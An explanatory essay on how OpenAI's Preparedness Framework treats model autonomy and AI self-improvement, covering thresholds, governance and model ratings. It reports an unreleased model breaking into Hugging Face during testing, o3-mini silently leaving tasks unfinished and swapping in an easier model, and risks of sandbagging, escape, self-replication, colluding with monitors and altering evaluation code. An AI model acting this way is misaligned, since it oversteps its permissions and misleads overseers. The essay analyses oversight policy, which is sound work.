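# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats model autonomy and AI self-improvement

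## What the Preparedness Framework is and how it binds OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written policy for deciding when an AI model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards and when the company must stop developing it. OpenAI (2023) published the first version as a beta on 18 December 2023 (the 2023 framework). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, replaced it as Version 2 (the 2025 framework). Both versions deal with very large harms, while OpenAI's other safety work covers offensive or mistaken answers.

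Several AI developers have policies of this kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists their shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These include conditions for halting development, rules on when and how thoroughly to test, and some form of oversight. The basic design is that the developer names a capability that could do great damage, describes the level at which it would become a serious threat, tests its models against that level, and commits in advance to what it will do if a model reaches it.

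For biological and chemical weapons, for example, the 2025 framework sets its lower threshold, High, at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a known weapon. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help has to go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, and include tasks such as fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

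The framework describes its capability thresholds in words, and people decide whether a model meets them. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold but doesn't prove it. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs them with any other evidence. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as an outside evaluation or a study in a working laboratory. If it concludes that the model has reached High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could come about, which safeguard addresses each route, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

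The Critical threshold is above High. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. In biology, for example, a model that lets an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones would count as Critical. The framework calls for adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed, and for a Critical model it also calls for them during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release the model.

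By "severe harm", the Preparedness Framework means a disaster that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or one whose economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost its victims five billion dollars would fall well short of that threshold. OpenAI says it chose this definition to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size.

Size alone doesn't earn a capability a place in the policy. For OpenAI to make it a Tracked Category, which means testing each covered model against set thresholds, the risk must meet five criteria:

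- there is a plausible causal route from the capability to the harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe in the sense just given;
- the harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI;
- the damage is immediate, or else nobody could feasibly undo it.

Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several others, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself, into Research Categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. The 2023 list had four entries: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included AI research.

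### Why AI research appears in a safety policy

Of the three areas the Preparedness Framework has tracked since 2025, two involve direct harm: a biological weapon can kill people, and a cyberattack can shut down a hospital. The framework tracks the third, AI self-improvement, because of what it could lead to. AI research by itself injures nobody, and OpenAI's own staff do it every day.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term more loosely, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. That process is already under way. OpenAI estimates internally that between March and October 2026 the success rate of its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two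 to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But AI systems do not yet develop their successors on their own, as the stricter definition requires. OpenAI describes people as still central to the work, and estimates that the same agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. It adds that publishing these estimates should not be taken as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

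In the 2025 framework, OpenAI says a major acceleration in AI development could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its current oversight practices can find and deal with them, including risks to human control of the system itself. In a hypothetical case, a developer needs twenty weeks to produce a new generation of model and six weeks to test it. If AI systems doing the research cut development to four weeks while testing still takes six, the next generation will exist before testing of the last is finished, and the backlog will grow with each generation. OpenAI put the concern more starkly in 2023, writing that a model able to do AI research with full autonomy "could set off an intelligence explosion", an older phrase for runaway growth in machine capability.

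Faster AI development does not necessarily accelerate out of control. The 2023 framework already acknowledged that a model short of full autonomy might produce only bounded improvements, and that limited access to computing power would hold it back. Testing can also get faster. OpenAI said it relied more on automated evaluations in 2025 because its releases had become more frequent, and AI could presumably help write and run those evaluations.

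That last remedy has a weakness, because the systems that need checking would do part of the checking. The danger here is less the speed of the research than whether anyone can trust it. OpenAI discusses this problem in its safety report on GPT-6.2, a pair of models from November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the passage. According to OpenAI, a model working as a researcher could alter evaluation code or results, introduce vulnerabilities into research software, or mislead its human colleagues about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, yet it could compromise the safety measures on which later models depend.

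### Development, internal deployment and external deployment

Both worries could come true before any customer uses a model, so a rule about release alone is not enough. A model goes through three stages. Development is training and modifying the model, including the tests staff run along the way. Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's staff start using the model for work, such as writing code or running experiments. External deployment is release to anyone outside OpenAI, whether a few selected customers or the public.

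OpenAI sets different protections for each stage. Its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. A model is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend.

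Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a news report on the same pair of models, describes an example of the middle stage. Before widening internal use of the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its programming tool Codex, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, tightened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. The first stage is also risky. During a test in July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

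The 2025 framework applies to every frontier model (one at or near the leading edge of capability) that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. If forecasts suggest that a model still in training could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will pick a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) and apply the policy to it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Coverage before release therefore depends heavily on forecasts and on what counts as "substantial". This is especially important for self-improvement, because the model that matters most may be one that OpenAI never releases.

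### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of staff from across OpenAI. It reads the two reports on each covered model and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or judge the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which the 2025 framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates, approves or rejects them and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors oversees leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order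 a different course.

On paper, only the board can overrule the chief executive. The advisory group's influence depends on the quality of its reasoning and the record it leaves. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, within limits for sensitive material. They can also report suspected violations of the policy.

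Under the 2023 arrangement, the chief executive also made decisions by default, the advisory group could not block him, and the board could reverse him. It differed in who did the groundwork and how much the board was told without asking. OpenAI gave the testing and forecasting to a dedicated Preparedness team, which was to send a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the full board. Leadership was to consult the board on appointments to the group. The company also promised independent audits of its risk scores and asked for safety drills for fast-moving emergencies at least once a year.

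The 2025 framework does not include a named Preparedness team or a monthly report. OpenAI gave the drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. It now offers outside evaluation if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and if such evaluation is available and feasible. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

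OpenAI can also change the framework. As with other decisions, the advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, subject to the board. The company has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. No outside party has to agree to a change, although OpenAI has carried relevant parts of its approach over into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that addresses legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI notes there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, since the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own evolving practice. For the most part, the framework binds OpenAI as a public promise does. The company can break or rewrite it, but outsiders can check the company's actions against the published text.

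### Timeline

- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework (Beta), with model autonomy as one of four tracked risk categories.
- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI published Version 2, which made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category and moved other parts of model autonomy to the Research Categories.
- **July 2026:** An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing.
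- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported.
- **1 September 2026:** In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level.
- **17 November 2026:** OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released externally at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

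## The 2023 framework: model autonomy and the limit on further development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives two reasons for tracking model autonomy. People could misuse an autonomous model on a large scale, since the model could adapt to changing conditions and evade attempts to shut the operation down. A model would also need autonomy before it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, improve itself or acquire resources.

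OpenAI graded the risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. For model autonomy, the levels were:

- Low: the model can take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to.
- Medium: the model can reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by starting a rented server on Amazon's cloud or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr. A model also counts as Medium if, with basic scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), it can complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or practice codebase.
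- High: the model can carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's working codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example is a change to its own code that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code.
- Critical: the model can survive and copy itself in the outside world, at a profit and with minimal human instruction; or it can copy itself out past the security in force at the time; or it can do AI research with full autonomy.

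OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. It thought a High model would speed up AI research immediately.

### Three abilities in one category

A model needed only one of the three quite different abilities in the last entry to count as Critical. To survive and replicate, a model has to earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself on them. To escape, it has to get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) past OpenAI's defences, which is a hacking problem. To do AI research, it has to think of better training methods, write the code and run the experiments. It could do all of that without leaving the company's servers.

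The dangers also differ. OpenAI worried that a model able to replicate and escape would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. With AI research, it worried about runaway improvement. OpenAI said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency and partly to keep the list of categories short. Readers could easily miss part of this category. The newspaper Dawn (2023), for example, said it covered, in particular, whether a model can escape its programmers' control, and did not mention AI research.

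The grouping also left a gap in the scale. The High level covered only research, so a model that was getting steadily better at surviving on its own or escaping would stay at Medium until it could do either with minimal instruction, and would then jump straight to Critical. A model capable of either would probably be a good enough programmer to reach High through research first, but the definitions didn't guarantee this. OpenAI promised to act on forecasts as well as test results, which would help if its staff predicted the jump.

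For the Critical level of research ability, OpenAI's example of fully autonomous research is a model that can "autonomously identify and validate a 2x compute efficiency improvement". That means finding a way to train a model to the same performance with half the computing power, and running experiments to confirm that it works. OpenAI introduced this with "e.g.", so the doubling illustrates the threshold rather than defining it. OpenAI also didn't specify how large a model the gain must work on, how much time and computing power the AI may use to find it, or whether one such gain is enough. The size of the model matters because a method that halves the computing power needed to train a tiny model may not help with a large one.

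Still, a doubling is a substantial gain by the framework's own standards. OpenAI promised to rerun its tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled, so a model that met the example would by itself have produced a change about as large as the one that required new tests.

### Scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI planned to give each model two scores in every category. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test the model without safety measures and try to get the most dangerous performance it could, using tailored prompts and versions trained further for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests with safety measures in place, again looking for the worst case. A model might score High for biological weapons before mitigation because it explains how to make them, and Medium afterwards because it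 refuses and resists attempts to get around the refusal.

OpenAI counted many measures as mitigations. It could limit who could get hold of a model, for example by dividing up access within the company. It could limit what people could do with the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or offering it only to trusted users. It could also remove dangerous material from the training data.

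The pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model, because someone who stole it could get around the safety measures. If a model reached High before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden security against theft. This might mean restricting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in tightly controlled environments.

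The post-mitigation score determined what OpenAI could do with the model, under two rules:

- OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below after mitigation.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored High or below after mitigation.

The deployment rule applied only to release outside the company, because OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". If a model was still High after mitigation, OpenAI could not sell access to it, but its staff could use it and keep making it more capable. This matters more for autonomy than for weapons, because a High autonomy rating meant the model was useful for OpenAI's own research. The company could have used such a model to build the next model without breaking either rule.

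### The limit on further development

The 2023 framework's second rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a model whose risk is still rated Critical after mitigation. OpenAI could continue developing a model rated Critical before mitigation, provided it had enough safeguards to bring the score down to High by the time the model reached the Critical level. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI could not develop models rated Critical, which is correct only for the rating after mitigation.

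OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical cybersecurity case. Its staff discover a much better way of prompting models, and their new projections show that a model will reach Critical within six months, once it finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then stops training the model, before it has the dangerous capability, until mitigations are ready that will keep its score at High. The company also tightens security against everyone who would now want to steal the model. If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they check the result before the company resumes the work that would take the model to Critical.

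The rule had an exception for "safety-enhancing development", which OpenAI could continue during a halt. The company could resume work on capabilities only if it could reasonably assure itself that doing so was safe. OpenAI would decide which work counted as safety-enhancing, and the distinction is often unclear. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful. OpenAI also described pausing deployment or development as a last resort that might be necessary.

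For a model that was Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also required "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. This requirement is central to the autonomy problem because a model acting on its own initiative, for example by escaping, could cause harm without anyone misusing it.

The requirement was narrow, though, because a model that copied itself onto outside servers on a user's instructions would still meet it. OpenAI relied on its other rules to prevent that. The requirement was also vague, since OpenAI did not explain what would make the evidence dependable or what would happen if it had none. The sentence appears under the heading "Restricting development", so the natural reading is that work on capabilities could not continue without the evidence. Good evidence would be hard to get because it would have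 to show what a model does when it has a real chance to escape, and nobody wants to create that situation for a test.

### How a mitigation could lower an autonomy score

Both rules assume that safety measures can lower a score. In the case of weapons, the danger comes from a person asking for help, so the model can reduce it by refusing. It is less clear how safety measures would lower the score for autonomy, where the danger may come from the model itself.

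OpenAI's only worked example is a sample scorecard with invented results, which it labelled "illustrative". The imaginary model scores Medium for autonomy before mitigation and Low afterwards. Before mitigation, it can buy server space with extensive scaffolding and do some jobs on Fiverr with help, but afterwards it fails at both. OpenAI did not explain which mitigation caused this. Three other autonomy tests in the sample cover whether the model can cheat to get a high score, carry out long research-engineering tasks, or break through the defences around its own weights. The imaginary model fails all three before mitigation, so the example doesn't show a mitigation lowering a score for research or escape.

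Escape is the easiest of the three abilities to mitigate. OpenAI defined the threshold relative to its current security, so better security would lower the score even if the model stayed the same, and a lapse in security could raise it.

To reduce the risk of a model replicating itself, OpenAI could train it to refuse replication tasks, or cut off its access to money and the open internet. Refusals help if a user asks the model to replicate, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do unprompted, because the model still has the skill. Cutting off access works better, but many customers want an agent because it can use the internet and buy things.

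AI research is the hardest case. OpenAI could limit the model's computing power or have a person approve every experiment, and the model would no longer do research with full autonomy. Either measure would mitigate the risk, but only as long as OpenAI kept it in place. The company would have a strong reason to relax it, since a model that can work without supervision is more useful to its researchers. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the post-mitigation score with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

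### An early reading: welcome, but underspecified

On the day OpenAI published the framework, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, called it a good day for AI safety in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023). He approved of the basic design, in which OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities, decide in advance how the results would affect security, release and further development, and make those commitments public. He also welcomed the board's right to be kept informed and to overrule the company's leadership, which he considered rare among the leading AI developers.

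Stein-Perlman complained that the document was underspecified. OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day, but the tests were only illustrative and the company had not yet launched the scorecard. It had also given almost no details about how it would improve its security. He thought OpenAI would eventually have to explain what evidence of alignment would be enough, and he regretted that the deployment rule seemed to cover only external release. He also couldn't tell what would happen if OpenAI had to share a dangerous model with its partner Microsoft, which might then deploy it.

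A day later Stein-Perlman withdrew most of his praise because he had come to think the High and Critical thresholds were far too high, though he still preferred the framework to having none. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint about the thresholds. The missing tests were easier to fix, and OpenAI partly fixed that problem by publishing real tests and scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompanied its models.

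### Ratings before April 2025

OpenAI rated its general-purpose model GPT-4o Low for autonomy. The tests included setting up an open-source language model through a cloud account and writing simple software that could help with fraud.

Operator, an agent that uses a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, also got a Low rating. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (23 January 2025) describes three main tasks that test whether a model could acquire resources for itself. Operator had to build a profit-making gateway to OpenAI's models, reach the last payment step on a site that rents out AI processors, and run an open-source language model on a server. It succeeded at the rental task in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed prompts, but never at the other two.

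OpenAI required a success rate above 10% on all three main tasks for a rating above Low, so it rated Operator Low. Requiring all three makes sense for replication, because a model that can rent a server but can't run anything on it can't keep itself running for long. But Operator failed largely because it used the screen poorly. It would read a long Bitcoin address and retype it with mistakes instead of copying and pasting it. It created a Bitcoin wallet in only 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. Part of the low score therefore came from a weakness that a better interface might remove. The framework also listed starting a rented server as an example of Medium.

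On 31 January, OpenAI (2025) gave its first Medium rating for autonomy to o3-mini, a small, fast model that was particularly good at coding. OpenAI based the rating on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model has to fix without seeing the tests used to check its work. A near-final version solved 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. With a simpler setup, the launch version solved 39%, less than the 48% an earlier model, o1, solved. The rating thus depended heavily on the tools OpenAI gave the model.

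Because o3-mini performed poorly on tests of real research work, OpenAI did not rate it High. In one test, it had to reproduce changes that OpenAI's employees had made to the company's own code, and it scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the score was due to confusion about the format for using tools, since the model often tried to call one that didn't exist. If so, the score is poor evidence that the model couldn't do the work. There was also evidence from MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. With ten attempts at each, the best OpenAI model won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, and o3-mini was more than ten percentage points behind.

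The replication tests showed that people need to read the results as well as count them. In one task, o3-mini had to set up a server running a particular open-source model, Mistral 7B. It sometimes passed the automatic grading, but OpenAI's staff read those attempts and found that it had left major parts of the task unfinished without saying so. In several runs it had used an easier model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes.

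Less than four weeks later, OpenAI rated a second model, deep research, Medium. Deep research, which carries out long investigations on the internet, ran on an early version of o3, a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified and did better than any earlier model at reproducing employees' code changes, exceeding o1 by 30%. It won medals in only 11% of the machine-learning competitions. OpenAI explained why the model was not High in almost the same words it had used for o3-mini, even though o3-mini had scored zero on the code changes. OpenAI did not give a threshold score for High in either report, so outsiders could not tell how close deep research had come.

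OpenAI made little use of the idea that mitigations lower an autonomy score. The Safety Advisory Group gave o3-mini the same ratings before and after mitigation, "to err on the side of caution", and deep research also remained Medium after mitigation. Both reports list the safety measures OpenAI had taken, including better security, which would help against theft or escape. The only one that mentioned autonomy risks was work on threat models for escape and self-improvement, which analyse how those harms could happen. Neither report describes an autonomy test in which the model tried to break through the defences around its own weights, although OpenAI had included one in its 2023 sample scorecard.

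A larger model did not necessarily get a higher rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model Low for autonomy, although it was the company's largest at the time. OpenAI dropped the category in Version 2, and o3 and o4-mini were the first models it launched under the new rules. None of the models in these reports had scored above Medium for autonomy, so the category never triggered the limit on further development.

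## The 2025 framework: AI self-improvement as a separate category

In April 2025, OpenAI split the model autonomy category. It made AI research a separate Tracked Category, called AI self-improvement, and moved most of the rest into two Research Categories. The company explained that these were distinct aspects of the old category, that it tested for each differently, and that only self-improvement had a threat model mature enough for a Tracked Category.

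| Ability in the 2023 category | Place in the 2025 framework | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Tracked Category: AI self-improvement | Security controls at High, a halt in development at Critical |
| Acting for long stretches without direction | Research Category: long-range autonomy | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources | Research Category: autonomous replication and adaptation | OpenAI turns it into a Tracked Category |
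| Escaping from OpenAI's servers | No category of its own | Depends on how the model escapes |

### What the Research Categories trigger

A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms OpenAI associates with the High level. OpenAI gives a cyberattack as an example. The model must also be able to trick people when the plan requires it.

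OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report on misalignment for a model that is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. The report has to show that the model could not get around human control and cause severe harm by itself. OpenAI lists five claims that could support this: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, its overseers would catch it, or the system gives it no means of causing the harm. One claim can be enough to rule out a given route to harm, so OpenAI can use a model's poor results on tests of long-range autonomy as evidence in the report.

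It isn't clear whether a model must show long-range autonomy before OpenAI has to provide the report. On a literal reading, a High rating in any Tracked Category is enough, and that would include self-improvement. But OpenAI titled this column of its table "Potential response", which is weaker than a commitment.

To meet the definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, a model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to sustain itself and expand, and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using abilities that belong to a Tracked Category. In 2023, a model that could support itself in the outside world at a profit was Critical even if it harmed nobody. Under the 2025 definition, a model that paid for its servers with honest freelance work would not qualify, and neither would one that paid for them by hacking banks, because OpenAI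 would count the hacking under cybersecurity.

If a model did qualify, OpenAI's listed response is to make the area a Tracked Category, which would require OpenAI to write thresholds for it. OpenAI doesn't name a test result that would prompt this. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of each Research Category and considers whether the evidence justifies a change.

Escape is the hardest part of the old model autonomy category to find in the 2025 framework. In 2023, the ability to get past OpenAI's current security was enough by itself for a Critical rating, but the 2025 framework has no equivalent entry. The closest is in the cybersecurity row, where OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI therefore requires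 safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

Two of the other three Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, affect how far a self-improvement rating can be trusted, though none of the three came from the Critical definition of model autonomy. Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly. If OpenAI finds it, the response is to test in a way that overcomes it, or to assume that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. Undermining safeguards covers a model that deceives its overseers, colludes with another AI system that is supposed to watch it, or plants weaknesses in the safeguards' code. If such a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, its safeguards have to work despite the behaviour OpenAI found. The last category, nuclear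 and radiological threats, came from the 2023 weapons category, and the response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

### The High threshold: an engineer for every researcher

The framework rates a model High for self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A research engineer writes the code for experiments, runs them and fixes them when they break. A mid-career engineer can do this without much supervision but would not usually decide what the lab studies.

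In 2023, OpenAI defined High by the tasks a model could do in a company's codebase. The new definition is based on the model's effect on a whole organisation, while the High threshold for biology is based on the help a model can give. An effect depends on use as well as ability. Under a literal reading of the definition, the same model could therefore be High at a company whose researchers have learned to hand work over to it and below High at one where they haven't. OpenAI has to test a model before deployment, when its staff may have had little time to learn how to use it this way.

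To measure the threshold directly, OpenAI would need to know how much its researchers got done in 2024, how much they would have done with a good engineer each, and how much they get done with the model. Suppose a researcher finished ten experiments a month in 2024 and would have finished sixteen with an engineer's help. The model reaches the High threshold once it enables the same researcher to finish sixteen. OpenAI would have to estimate the figure of sixteen unless it had assigned engineers to a group of researchers and counted the experiments they finished.

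Counting experiments is also a poor measure, because a model that makes experiments easier to run will encourage people to run more pointless ones. Counting lines of code has the same problem. OpenAI cares about research progress, which has no obvious unit.

An extra engineer also doesn't double anyone's output. If a ten-week project involved four weeks of engineering and six weeks of thinking and waiting for computers, an assistant who did all the engineering in the background would cut it only to six weeks, making it about 1.7 times as fast. If OpenAI's projects were similar, High would correspond to a fairly modest acceleration of research, well short of the fivefold speed-up in the definition of Critical.

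The fixed baseline is sensible. If OpenAI compared each new model with the previous year's researchers, who already had the previous model, every step might look small and no model would ever cross the threshold. But comparing models with a fixed baseline gets harder every year. By late 2026, OpenAI has different staff, more computing power and different methods, and it can't easily find out how its current researchers would perform with the tools of 2024.

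Someone also has to judge whether a model's abilities are equivalent to those of one good engineer. A model might write code much faster than any engineer, and run as a hundred copies at once, yet fail to detect that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, argues that the High threshold is low enough, since models below it aren't scary in this category. That seems right for the danger OpenAI had in mind, because a model less useful than a good engineer is unlikely to speed up research so much that OpenAI's oversight can't keep up.

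### The Critical threshold: twenty weeks of progress in four

A model is Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates here with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent. This should be visible before research speeds up dramatically.
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. This is visible only once the acceleration has happened.

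OpenAI uses the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as its example of a generation, and "just 4 weeks" as its example of the faster pace. If four weeks is one fifth of the 2024 time, the same step took 20 weeks in 2024.

OpenAI doesn't explain which dates it used. It previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. It announced o3 later that December and released it in April 2025. The two full releases were about nineteen weeks apart, which fits the example well. But the preview of o1 came only about fourteen weeks before the announcement of o3, and about thirty-one weeks before its release. One fifth of those periods would be just under three weeks and just over six weeks, so the choice of dates can change the threshold by a factor of two.

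The amount of progress required also depends heavily on how long the pace must last, and "several months" could mean three months or six. At four weeks per generation, three months is enough for three generations, which would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. Six months is enough for six generations, which would have taken 120 weeks.

OpenAI measures this in wall-clock time, meaning calendar time regardless of how many people, chips or AI agents are working in parallel. If the main training run for a new model takes three weeks, everything else has to fit into one week. OpenAI could shorten the run by using more chips, with no help from AI. Because the definition says "causing", the company would have to separate the model's contribution from that of extra staff and hardware to apply the lagging indicator. That indicator could also miss AI-driven research. If chips were scarce, a generation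 might still take ten weeks even with AI systems doing all the research, and only the leading indicator would show it.

The lagging indicator is also an imperfect sign of fully automated research, because people using very good AI tools might reach five times the 2024 pace while still making the important decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That statement would not be enough to show that the lagging indicator was unmet, because it concerns full autonomy.

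*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post criticizing the threshold, points out that OpenAI has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to decide whether progress between two pairs of releases is equivalent, and no figure for "several months". Equivalence is hard to judge in practice. Mowshowitz, for example, found GPT-6.2 Astra extremely impressive from some angles and disappointingly similar to past models from others. A company could find a benchmark to support either calling such a model a new generation or not.

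Other terms are just as open to interpretation. "Superhuman" could mean better than a typical research scientist, better than the best one, or better than a whole team. It might refer to running experiments, where a model's speed is a big advantage, or to knowing which ideas are worth trying. "Sustainably" leaves it unclear whether one slow generation would restart the period over which progress must be sustained. OpenAI dropped the 2023 example of fully autonomous research, a validated doubling in compute efficiency, which had gaps of its own but described a result that an engineer could check.

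### What OpenAI requires at each threshold

For a model that is High in self-improvement, the table of Tracked Categories lists only security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. Under that standard, OpenAI strictly limits access to the model, requires multi-factor authentication, and uses several layers of defence. It also has more than one person approve changes to critical systems, keeps security staff on call day and night, and brings in outside auditors. The controls cover insiders as well as outside attackers. They make sense for this category because anyone who stole the model could use it as a research assistant to speed up a rival project with no safeguards.

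OpenAI requires more at High in the other two categories. In biology, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity, it requires those safeguards and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against misalignment. The self-improvement row oddly omits the misalignment requirement, even though a model that does AI research for OpenAI will do most of it inside the company.

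Other parts of the framework partly fill this gap. Before deploying any High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk, and the Research Categories seem to add the misalignment report. The framework can therefore be read narrowly, as requiring only good security for self-improvement, or broadly, as requiring these other measures too. The narrow reading has some support, because only the table deals with self-improvement specifically. The broader reading fits the general rule better, and OpenAI calls the table's entries "guidelines", which suggests that they are not a complete list.

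At the Critical level, OpenAI's listed response is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It uses nearly the same wording for all three Tracked Categories. In 2025, OpenAI had no such standard. Its examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment were all for the High level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

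#### Why preparations have to start before Critical

In the self-improvement category, the High threshold serves mainly as a warning. OpenAI names no particular harm at this level and describes the threshold as a milestone suggesting that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model is Critical, and it wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model is High, because AI may speed up research after that point and shorten the time left before Critical. Suppose that getting from High to Critical would take eighteen months at the 2024 pace of research, and that building the necessary security would take twelve. A company that started building at High would expect to finish six months early. If AI then doubled the pace of research, Critical would arrive after nine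 months, three months before the security was ready.

AI might also speed up the security work, but probably not all of it. A company still has to hire and vet guards, install equipment and wait for auditors. Safety research could benefit more, provided people can trust what the model produces.

OpenAI doesn't define "significant progress". Of the three investments, only security is a requirement in the High row. OpenAI could meet that requirement and still be far behind on safety research, which it would arguably need most if a model were about to take over developing its successors.

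### How a model gets its rating

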